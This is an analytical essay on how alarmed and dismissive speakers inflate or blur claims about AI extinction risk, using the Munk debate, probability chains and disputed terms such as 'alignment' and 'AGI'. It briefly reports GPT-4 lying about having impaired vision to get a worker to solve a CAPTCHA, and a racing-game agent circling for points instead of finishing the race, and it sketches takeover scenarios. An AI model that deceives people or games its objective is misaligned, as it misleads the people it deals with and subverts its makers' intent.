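# Strategic ambiguity and claim inflation in public arguments about AI risk

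## What alarmed and dismissive speakers claim about AI risk

Strategic ambiguity and claim inflation can both leave an audience believing more than the evidence supports. Strategic ambiguity is wording that allows several readings and benefits the speaker, whether or not the speaker intends the ambiguity. Claim inflation occurs when people repeat a claim and, without new evidence, increase the likelihood, severity, speed or scope it describes. Both appear in public arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), among people who warn of those dangers and people who play them down.

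The argument reached a wide public in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and, days later, President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

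In exchanges like these, it helps to separate a modest claim from a sweeping one. The modest claim is narrower, and the speaker can defend it with the evidence offered. The sweeping claim is broader, and that evidence does not establish it, but it is what the audience takes away or what the speaker wants them to accept. A slide is an unannounced move between the two. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a well-known form of it as the motte-and-bailey doctrine.

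### Who speaks

Some of the loudest warnings come from inside the AI labs. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Executives disagree with one another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for the industry to slow down, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, calls predictions of catastrophe irresponsible. Academic researchers are divided too. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, considers extinction a significant risk, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks it very unlikely. The debate also includes campaigners, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; investors, such as Marc Andreessen, who fears excessive caution more than AI itself; journalists and commentators; and officials,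 up to the president.

Nearly all of these speakers, alarmed or dismissive, have something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips the AI industry runs on. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that talk of existential risk can bring AI companies publicity, recruits and investment, and can bring media companies readers. Campaigners depend on donors. Such an interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false.

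Bristow and her colleagues reject the familiar caricature of two camps, in which "AI ethics" researchers care about bias and inequality now and "AI safety" researchers care about extinction later. They argue that the groups overlap, disagree internally, and leave out regulators, investors, open-source developers and many others. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds a third pole, the accelerationists, who want AI companies free to race ahead. He notes that people have proposed allying each pair of poles against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, for example, the ethicist Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together that existential risk from AI is not real.

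In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the forecast that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. He also says that AI already causes harm, that power is concentrating dangerously in a few companies, and that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, for which he partly blames talk of doom, could rank among humanity's gravest mistakes. Because a speaker can dismiss one risk and be alarmed about another, "alarmed" and "dismissive" are useful only as labels for what a speaker says about a particular risk.

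### Extinction and existential risk

Extinction means that every human dies. Existential risk, as the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term, is the risk of either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that nobody can end. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) acknowledge Ord's usage but propose to read the term primarily as extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate discuss. Bristow and her colleagues record another use among ethics researchers, for whom a risk can be existential for a particular person or community.

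Extinction is only one of the outcomes that count as existential, so the probability of an existential catastrophe can never be lower than the probability of extinction, and it may be much higher. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and an 8% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Her estimate of existential risk is 10%, and a newspaper that reports it as a "10% chance that AI kills us all" gives a figure five times her estimate of extinction.

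### The alarmed claims, from weakest to strongest

The most modest claim is that AI systems sometimes do what their makers did not intend. No informed critic disputes this, and there are recorded cases. Developers trained a program to collect points in a computer racing game, and it learned to go round in circles picking up points without finishing the race. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, by hiring a worker online and telling him that it was a person with impaired vision.

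A somewhat stronger claim, made by many researchers, is that no one has solved the alignment problem for superintelligence. The alignment problem is the task of making a system pursue the aims its makers want, and a superintelligence is a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. This claim is about present knowledge and does not predict what will happen.

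The 2023 statement goes further, treating extinction as a possibility serious enough to deserve the world's attention. But it gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both sincerely sign it.

Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. These are very high figures for such an event, though even one in three makes survival twice as likely as extinction.

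In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They are close to certain of this conditional claim, but they add that nobody has built a superintelligence yet and that people can still prevent it.

The most sweeping alarmed claim is that AI will probably kill everyone soon, with no condition attached. Readers may take that message from *AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030, not 2027. A detailed story about how events might unfold is also different from an estimate that they probably will.

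Evidence for a weaker claim in this range barely supports the stronger ones. The racing-game case shows that AI systems sometimes behave in unintended ways, but it is almost no help in judging whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

### The dismissive claims, from weakest to strongest

The mildest dismissive claim is that extinction scenarios are uncertain, and many alarmed people would agree. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, says in an endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he doubts the current path of AI leads to extinction. He allows that this may be a failure of his imagination and wants governments to consider safeguards anyway. His view is compatible with the milder alarmed claims.

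A stronger position is that the danger is real but not urgent. Brookings took this position in July 2025 and advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more pressing harms, partly because it judged that AI agents were then nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician, so there was plenty of time. A claim about urgency that rests on current AI capabilities needs to be checked again as the systems improve.

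In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell called the idea that AI systems could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She added that dwelling on it draws attention away from things that matter now. This second claim is separate from the first, because the probability of extinction doesn't determine whether talking about it crowds out other concerns.

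Some claims go beyond "very unlikely" to zero. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang told CBS there is "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. In the same interview, Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate. The two statements are compatible because the first covers only one outcome by one date, but a viewer who remembers only the zero will take away a much broader reassurance than he gave.

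Other dismissals concern the people who give the warnings, and these too vary in strength:

- Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the limited point that a warning of extinction can double as an advertisement for the power of the product.
- Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), goes from "can double as" to "is", and calls the extinction story a fantasy that distracts from damage AI already does.
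- Huang says of those spreading fear that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he also says that he does not know what their motives are.
- Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, extends the charge to everyone who tells the story, and says flatly that the death of humanity is not coming.

The most dismissive claim is that the danger is invented. In a post reproduced in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and listed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world among the hoaxes he was breaking.

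Claims about motive and claims about danger need different evidence, because a warning can be right or wrong whether or not the speaker profits from it. Someone who calls the warnings a hoax must also show that the people giving them do not believe them. Marcus, who has no sympathy for extinction forecasts, sees good reason to think that at least some companies really believe such claims. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, that counts against the charge that the warnings are a sales trick, but it does not show whether the worried people have judged the danger correctly.

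### Six ways a claim can grow

Any claim in either range can grow in one of six ways, or in several at once. The examples are invented.

| What changes | The claim at first | The claim after it has grown |
|---|---|---|
| From could to will | "Thieves could use this chatbot to plan a robbery." | "Thieves will use this chatbot to plan robberies." |
| Probability | "An AI takeover is unlikely." | "There is no chance of an AI takeover." |
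| Severity | "A faulty trading program could cost a bank millions." | "A faulty trading program could ruin the world economy." |
| Speed | "Software may replace most translators within twenty years." | "Software may replace most translators within two years." |
| From one system or test to all AI | "This chatbot failed a logic puzzle." | "AI cannot reason." |
| From fact to policy | "The model gave dangerous instructions in 3 of 100 trials." | "Governments must ban such models." |

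The takeover and logic puzzle examples show that speakers inflate dismissals as readily as warnings. Moving from "could" to "will" differs from changing a probability estimate, because "could" gives no estimate. It is true of anything possible, however remote, so a speaker who jumps from it to "will" has skipped the question of likelihood. The step from fact to policy is easy to miss because the fact may be accurate. A ban may be the right response to the trials, but the case for one also depends on questions the trials don't settle: what the model is good for, whether a less burdensome remedy exists, and how much risk people are willing to accept.

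A claim about AI risk can grow stronger as it passes from person to person, even if no one changes it much. For example, a researcher writes that a system could do something under test conditions, a press officer leaves out the conditions, and a headline writer changes "could" to "will".

### Why trust matters

Most people cannot test these claims themselves, and few have time to read the reports, so they have to judge whether the speakers know the subject, whether they are honest and whether they stand to gain. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that commentators in September 2026 assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Marcus says that laboratory staff can testify to what their colleagues believe, but that there is less reason to credit them with expertise about how the wider world works, and that the media rarely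 separate the two.

Listeners rely on the speaker, so someone who catches a scientist overstating one danger has some reason to doubt the scientist's other warnings, including the sound ones. Likewise, an official whose reassurance turns out to be too broad gives listeners some reason to doubt the official's other reassurances.

None of this makes a bold claim improper. Yudkowsky and Soares put their most extreme conclusion in the title of their book and write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Readers know what they are being asked to believe and can examine the case for it, as Marcus did when he judged the book's account of how AI would exterminate humanity weak and unconvincing. Messer, too, says outright that the death of humanity is not coming, and readers can ask him how he knows. A sweeping claim argued for openly may be wrong or badly supported, but it is not a slide. An author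 would be sliding if, when pressed on extinction, they defended only the statement that AI systems sometimes misbehave, and then went back to telling audiences that everyone will die.

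## How an argument moves between a modest and a sweeping claim

Nicholas Shackel introduced the motte-and-bailey doctrine in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), where he accused postmodernist writers of using a handful of rhetorical tricks to protect claims that critics had already refuted. The simplest was what he called a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous sentence with one reading that is exciting but false and another that is true but trivial. "Morality is socially constructed" is an example. Listeners hear that right and wrong are whatever a society decides. When someone objects, the speaker explains that by "morality" he meant people's beliefs about right and wrong, and it is trivially true that people acquire these partly from those around them.

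Shackel compares this move between claims to a motte-and-bailey castle, which has a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by pleasant open land, the bailey, with a ditch at its edge. The occupants live on the land because the tower is dark and damp. They retreat to the tower when attackers come in force and return to the land when the attackers give up. The bailey represents the sweeping claim that a speaker wants to make but can barely defend, and the motte represents the modest claim he falls back on.

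Shackel's main example is Michel Foucault, who wrote striking sentences about truth and power and also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced each "truth" in a passage with that definition, and the result was ordinary remarks about institutions. Anyone can try this with a key term. If a company defines a "safe" model as one that has passed the company's own tests, then "Parents can relax, because the model is safe" becomes "Parents can relax, because the model passed our tests", and a parent would want to know what the tests covered.

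### Why a doctrine is not a fallacy

Other writers took up the idea and called it a motte-and-bailey fallacy. In a 2014 post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel objected that a fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions, not an argument. A person can believe both the modest claim and the sweeping one without reasoning badly from one to the other. The reasoning goes wrong when someone offers arguments for the motte as support for the bailey. Shackel gives the crudest form as "Motte, therefore Bailey".

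If AI will kill everyone, then it can cause serious harm, but it could cause serious harm without killing everyone. A critic who refutes the extinction claim has therefore not refuted the claim about serious harm. Alarmed speakers go wrong when they present proof of harm as proof of extinction, or accuse anyone who doubts extinction of denying that AI is dangerous. Dismissive speakers go wrong when they rebut one extinction scenario and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. They can also retreat from "AI will not destroy us" to "nobody has shown that AI will destroy us", which is much easier to defend.

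A speaker can make any of these moves without using an ambiguous word. "Can" and "will" have different meanings, but an audience may not notice when a speaker switches between them.

### When different people hold the two claims

The modest and sweeping claims often come from different people. One researcher might tell a parliamentary committee that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, while an ally tells a podcast that everyone will be dead in ten years. Some people have defended such groups on the grounds that a fallacy requires a single argument, and here nobody has made one. Shackel accepts this point about fallacies, but he thinks critics can fairly hold people to a doctrine they all profess, even if some advance the sweeping claim (the bailey) while others protect them by defending the modest one (the motte).

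His answer suits a church or a party with a creed better than it suits the people who argue about AI. Bristow and colleagues found that the supposed camps overlap and disagree internally. Signing the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 did not commit anyone to the far stronger conditional claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Before blaming a group, a critic should be able to show a link between the two speakers. For example, the same organisation might publish both claims, or the researcher might recommend her ally's podcast to donors and disown it before the committee. If she only benefits from his exaggeration, the case against her is weaker, but she still has some duty to correct an audience she knows is confusing his claim with hers.

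### Equivocation, insinuation, denial and retraction

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses in an argument that needs a single sense. Suppose a developer argues, "Our model is safe, because it refuses to explain how to build weapons. Safe products need no special laws. So our model needs no special laws." In the first sentence "safe" means protected against one kind of misuse, and in the second it means harmless in general. If the word keeps either sense throughout, one of the first two sentences loses its support. "Intelligence" has at least two senses in warnings about AI, so it can be misused in the same way, and a speaker who gains from the confusion has little reason to clear it up.

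A speaker can also lead an audience to a claim without stating it. In October 2013 the Dutch government apologised to Russia for arresting a Russian diplomat. The next day the foreign minister, Frans Timmermans, posted a link on Facebook to Édith Piaf singing "Non, je ne regrette rien", with a note that she had died fifty years earlier. Many people took it as a jibe at Russia, but Timmermans replied that it had nothing to do with Russia. In her work on insinuation, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes what a speaker and a listener mutually understand from what is on the record between them. Someone who insinuates gets an idea across while keeping it off the record, so the listener can believe it and act on it but cannot easily hold the speaker to it. A lecturer on AI could do this by listing the animals that humans have driven to extinction, remarking that companies are now building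 something cleverer than humans, and leaving the audience to draw the conclusion.

The lecturer has deniability, because if a critic objects that there is no evidence of coming extinction, he can reply that he only described some biology. Ancient teachers of rhetoric sorted a defendant's possible replies into four kinds, which also suit accusations about words: I never said it; I said it but meant something else; I said it in the heat of the moment; you are in no position to judge me. The second is the most useful for defending a slide. It is less believable when the disputed meaning is closely tied to the words. A man with five children who says he has two will convince few people by pointing out that he does have two. Timmermans had a better case, since he often posted about music. People also disown the literal meaning of their words, usually by saying that they were exaggerating for effect.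 Yudkowsky and Soares ruled out that defence by telling readers that their book's title was not hyperbole.

Someone who denies a claim says he never made it, whereas someone who retracts it admits he made it and gives it up. Andone's *Strategic maneuvering in response to an accusation of inconsistency* examines retraction using pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a procedure for settling a difference of opinion by testing claims critically. On this account, retraction is a reasonable move. The speaker withdraws exactly what he said, and the critic may no longer demand that he defend it. The speaker must then act consistently with having given it up, or he is guilty of manipulation or deceit. He may offer a modified claim as long as the arguments he has already given still support it.

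Her example is a BBC interview from November 2006, in which Jon Sopel put it to William Hague, then the Conservatives' shadow foreign secretary, that the party had "flip flopped" on identity cards, which it had supported less than two years before. Hague answered that he had supported the principle, subject to how the details worked out, and that the details were not impressive. Andone reads this as an implicit retraction followed by a modified standpoint. Viewers could not tell from the interview alone how honest the answer was, because that depended on whether Hague had attached the condition when he first backed the cards or was rewriting his earlier position. When a speaker says "I only ever meant the narrower thing", it is worth checking that against what he said at the time.

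### When the accusation is itself an evasion

The rhetoric scholar Randy Harris saw a danger in Shackel's idea from the start. In *Commentary on Shackel* (2003), a reply to an early conference paper of Shackel's, he wrote that Shackel, who accuses postmodernists of retreating instead of fighting, is "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight". In *The motte-and-bailey fallacy* (2023), Jamal, a contributor to a philosophy forum, takes Harris to be describing something like a straw man. A critic who wrongly accuses a speaker of a motte-and-bailey, which is a retreat from a bold claim to a safe one, replaces the speaker's safe claim with a bold one, and that is a straw man.

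Harris is right about the danger, and Shackel adds to it by calling the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. That is too strong, because the diagnosis shows that a speaker has failed to support the sweeping claim, but someone else may be able to support it. Theories also normally have a well-tested centre and a more speculative edge, and researchers could hardly explore new ideas otherwise. In the AI debate, for example, a researcher might say that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and a critic might reply, "That's just your motte. What you really want is for us to believe we're all doomed." Even if the critic is right about what she wants, he has not answered her point about alignment.

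A related fault is to answer only the other side's weakest spokesman. Scott Alexander calls this the weak man fallacy in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Unlike a straw man, a weak man is a real opponent, but an unrepresentative one. Alexander credits a friend with observing that this is the mirror image of a motte-and-bailey. Someone using a motte-and-bailey defends his side's best claim, hoping to win acceptance for its worst, while someone attacking a weak man refutes the other side's worst claim, hoping to discredit its best. A writer who dismisses AI risk does this if he rebuts one predicted date for the end of the world and declares the whole worry over. An alarmed writer does it if she treats Trump's remark about a hoax as the sceptics' strongest argument.

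### Telling a slide from a concession

A speaker who says "All I'm saying is that the risk isn't zero" may be honestly giving up a larger claim or only retreating from it for the moment. The two sound the same at the time, and the difference is whether the speaker returns to the larger claim afterwards.

| What the record shows | What to call it |
|---|---|
| The speaker made the sweeping claim, met an objection and stopped making it | An honest concession |
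| He made it again later, with new evidence | A new argument, which needs a new answer |
| He made it again later, with nothing added | A slide |
| He never made it | A straw man, by the critic |

To apply the test, a critic needs the speaker's words from before the objection and from some time after it. One lapse could be carelessness; Shackel describes the tactic as "systematic vacillation". A scientist who concedes a point in a seminar but repeats the original claim on television the next evening has not withdrawn it for the people most likely to believe it. But she is not to blame if a newspaper prints the larger claim without her involvement. A speaker who says "I can show you that these systems deceive people in tests; I also suspect that they will one day be uncontrollable, though I can't prove it" has nothing to withdraw, because she holds both a modest claim and a sweeping one and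 has said which is which.

### What happens to the probability

Numbers show how far apart the two claims can be. In this invented chain, each estimate assumes that everything above it has already happened.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work | 90% | 90% |
| Some such system pursues aims that its makers did not intend | 50% | 45% |
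| People fail to stop it in time | 40% | 18% |
| Everyone dies | 30% | 5.4% |

The first line is the modest claim and the last is the sweeping one. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.054, or about 5%. A speaker who presents the excellent evidence for the first line and then asks the audience to be 90% sure of the last has inflated its probability nearly seventeenfold, even if everything he said about the first line was true.

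A dismissive speaker can misuse the same table by saying that the catastrophe "just isn't going to happen" because two of the three later steps are more likely to fail than to happen and the other has even odds. But 5.4% is more than one chance in twenty, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Being unsure about the steps does not support dismissal either, since someone who has no idea about any of the three and puts each at 50% ends up at about 11%. To get below one in a million, he would need to put all three at around 1%, which takes a good deal of confidence.

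Each estimate in the multiplication has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because bad outcomes tend to go together. If a system has unintended aims because its makers don't understand it, they will probably also find it harder to stop. Raising the probability that they fail to stop it from 40% to 70% raises the answer from 5.4% to about 9%. There may also be other ways for AI to kill everyone. If a terrorist's misuse of AI independently carried a 2% risk of doing so, the original 5.4% would rise to about 7%. Someone who wants a tiny number can also split the argument into ten steps and give each a reasonable-sounding 50%, which yields about one in a thousand. That is a mistake if some steps nearly guarantee the next, because the steps that follow them deserve 90% or more.

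### The Munk debate of June 2023

In a public debate in Toronto on 22 June, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat," and Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued against it (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI at the Université de Montréal, Tegmark is an MIT professor who had helped lead the call for a pause, and LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. The motion gives no date or probability, and it does not distinguish existing AI from AI that someone might build later. "Poses a threat" can mean that a catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, or that it is coming unless people act.

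The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, defined "existential" when he interviewed the four speakers beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian outlet. Like Ord, he included a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That definition was broad enough for the speakers to answer different questions.

Bengio took the motion to be about the future. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he didn't know whether machines smarter than people were three years away or thirty. He wanted to start preparing either way, because people could misuse such machines or lose control of them. Tegmark also had future systems in mind and described three ways they could wipe people out: machines with the wrong goals, malicious users, and an economy that gradually stops needing humans. Mitchell answered mostly about the AI of the time. She said that "right now" these systems have no desires or agency of their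 own, and she declined to guess about 500 years ahead. She also defined an existential risk as something that would kill essentially all of humanity, which is narrower than the definition Griffiths had just given her. LeCun took the question to be whether engineers would fail. He called making AI safe "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe, and said that if nobody could do it, people would not build the AI.

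So some of the apparent conflict was not real. Bengio and Mitchell, on opposite sides, agreed that the AI of 2023 would not end the world on its own. LeCun, who opposed the motion, told Griffiths that language models of the current type were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up ever produced human-level intelligence, which he doubted. But the debaters disagreed widely about probability, which the motion left out. In his summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, says that Tegmark put the risk above 10%, LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid, and Mitchell regarded it as negligible.

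LeCun kept to his sweeping claim in the debate, though some of his wording was more modest. A week earlier, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he had called an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". "A difficult, arduous engineering project" sounds more modest, but by von Wendt's account he still put the risk that night at about the level of an asteroid strike, so he had not withdrawn anything. He connected the two claims by arguing that people will either make AI safe or leave it alone. That argument is weak because it rests on a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, and on a technical solution of his own that he admitted nobody had built, "so we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said that he had a solution and so wasn't worried. His sweeping conclusion had thin support, but he stated both openly.

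Tegmark made a similar jump in the other direction. He told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one, and then said, "So this is very imminent stuff." People's opinions are some evidence about timing, but Tegmark went straight from reporting them to stating that superhuman intelligence was close.

The clearest case of inflation came afterwards and seems to have been accidental. Von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions at first gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to correct it. The figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. It therefore belongs in the first line of a chain like the one above. If that line is 10% to 50% and the invented later steps stay the same, the risk of extinction is between 0.6% and 3%. Von Wendt thanked Bengio and changed the entry,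 which counts as an honest concession under the test.

A later report slightly inflated even the debate's result. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the figures were 64% and 36%, and the organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because of the three-point swing. The voting system had failed during the event, so people voted later by email, and nobody has said how many did. A shift that small could easily be noise. A news item on the Munk Debates site then reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. If 20% of the audience had moved from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the swing would have been the same, but 37% would have changed their minds. The vote also didn't show which claim people had in mind, since someone who thought catastrophe possible but very unlikely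 could have voted either way.

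## Ambiguous terms and who benefits from them

The Munk debaters could argue past one another because "poses an existential threat" has several readings. Such vagueness is not always a mistake. Eisenberg, a communication scholar, argued in 1984 that clarity is the wrong standard for judging communication in organisations. People there pursue several, often conflicting, goals at once, and an ambiguous message can serve those goals better than a precise one.

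He saw three benefits in strategic ambiguity. It lets people with different aims act together, because each can read the shared goal in a way that suits them. It makes change easier, because members can reinterpret an old goal without renouncing it. And it protects people whom listeners already trust, because listeners fill the gaps in a vague message with what they already believe about the speaker. If a popular company and an unpopular one both promise "responsible AI", the popular one will get more credit for it.

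Paul and Strbiak objected on ethical grounds in 1997 that ambiguity also helps speakers escape blame. A company that promised "responsible AI" can release a harmful model and then point out that it never promised to test for that harm.

Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe one body of organisational research that treats ambiguity as an obstacle to collective action and another that treats it as a resource. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) describes both effects in a single cooperative. Vague job descriptions made key positions unworkable and brought on a crisis, while vague bylaws let members reinterpret the cooperative's goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. One cooperative cannot establish a rule, but ambiguous AI terms have also caused trouble when they leave unclear who has to do what.

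### Strategic polysemy and "glosslighting"

Polysemy means that one word has several related senses. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) distinguishes innocent polysemy, the ordinary flexibility of language that lets people call both a child and a breakfast healthy, from strategic polysemy, which exploits that flexibility for rhetorical, financial or ideological gain. Strategic polysemy need not be malicious, since puns depend on it too.

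They coin the word "glosslighting" for the form that they find throughout AI: "using technically redefined or polysemous terms to evoke familiar meanings", often emotionally powerful ones, while staying able to deny those meanings by falling back on a specialised definition. The result is the deniability that Camp found in insinuation, except that the speaker has a technical glossary to retreat to. Their cases include these three:

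| Term | What the public hears | What the technical term covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before the answer |
| Alignment | Moral harmony between machines and human values | Training a model towards stand-ins for those values, such as a score for how much people like its answers |
| Agent | Someone who acts on their own intentions and may be morally responsible | A program that maps inputs to outputs, often in a loop |

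Their example for "reasoning" is the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, a method of getting a model to write out intermediate steps. The paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says the method "elicits reasoning". For "agent" they quote Google's description of software that shows "reasoning, planning, and memory". They reply that such a system is a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

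LaCroix and colleagues argue that ambiguity can be strategic even when a researcher sincerely means only the technical sense, if the misreading is foreseeable and universities, companies, newspapers and investors reward the more exciting word. They compare it to phrases such as "inner city", which people can repeat without knowing that others use them as a racial code. Whatever the motive, whoever first called a false output a "hallucination" chose an old word with strong associations over a new one without them. LaCroix and colleagues call the continued use of such terms "wilful disregard", and they don't think scare quotes or a footnote excuse it.

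A charge of strategic polysemy is easier to bring if it doesn't require intent, but it could then apply to many ordinary technical words. LaCroix and colleagues use the term both ways, since earlier in their paper they write that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker does intend to communicate distinct senses. A "significant" result in statistics, for example, can be tiny, and a press office may benefit from the confusion. A critic who leaves out intent therefore has to show that audiences take the wider sense and that the speaker gains from it. LaCroix and colleagues offer suggestive headlines but no test of what readers understood.

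The term they coined, "glosslighting", has the same problem. It gets its force from "gaslighting", which means manipulating people into doubting their own sanity. They say in a footnote that glosslighting need not be deliberate and that, when it is, the psychology is probably different, but by their own standard a footnote is not enough.

### The critique and the systems of 2026

LaCroix and colleagues' boldest claim is that artificial intelligence, "in the sense that it is advertised today", "does not exist" as a current or impending reality. If they mean that no machine has a mind like a person's, philosophers still disagree, and better performance will not settle the question. If they mean that machines cannot do what companies advertise, the claim was wrong about much of what companies were advertising by late 2026. Anthropic said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting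 humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that its AI model, Claude, was already writing over 90% of its codebase in September. In November the company announced a breakthrough on what Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, calls a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem.

A few lines later, LaCroix and colleagues make the milder claim that there has always been a gap between the everyday meaning of "intelligence" and the technical reality. That is easy to defend, but it does not show that AI "does not exist". The word "impending" raises another problem, because analysing vocabulary cannot show what engineers will soon build.

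They also propose plain substitutes for the inflated terms, and some of these mislead in the other direction. They translate "reasoning" as multi-step pattern completion and call the improvement it brings on standard tests "alleged". A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of how it was produced, but a reader told only about "pattern completion" would not expect a machine to find new proofs. "Scheming" becomes "goal-conditioned text". GPT-4 did produce text when it told an online worker that it had impaired vision, but it also got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. A company whose model had deceived a customer might welcome the milder description.

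Other substitutes conflict with the paper's own argument. The body of the paper describes a made-up citation as a likely sequence given the model's training data, but the table of substitutes replaces "hallucination" with "divergence from training distribution". Neither description includes the most important fact, that the citation is false. The table also states flatly that a model asked about its internal states does not access them. Yet the body describes a test of introspection that a model passes only by reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data, cannot recover. Whether a given model passes has to be determined by experiment rather than by definition.

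Describing an agent as a loop is accurate, but it tells a reader little about what the agent can do. The same loop can write most of a company's software with a strong model but will fail at most tasks with a weak one. Plain words are still a good idea. The most useful ones describe what a system did, on which task, and how often it succeeded, and leave open whether it "really" thinks.

### What AGI and superintelligence mean

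"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, suggests a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, but laboratories have given it different definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, based on how well a system performs and on how many tasks, and put ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging". A claim in 2023 that AGI had arrived would therefore have been true by DeepMind's lowest level and false by OpenAI's charter. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoided the term as imprecise and used "powerful AI" instead, which he described as smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields.

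These differences in definition mattered most when money depended on them. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to change once OpenAI reached AGI. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning at least $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could recruit staff and raise money with a loose idea of AGI, but the two companies needed a way to tell whether it had been reached in order to apply their contract.

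The meaning of "superintelligence" varies just as much. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warning about a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans, which goes well beyond the usual sense. Yet in 2025 Meta was promising "personal superintelligence" that would help people reach their own goals, which sounds more like a very good assistant. A company can use the word in both its warnings and its advertising while leaving it unclear whether the meaning is the same.

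### The "Super Intelligence" order

In an executive order signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

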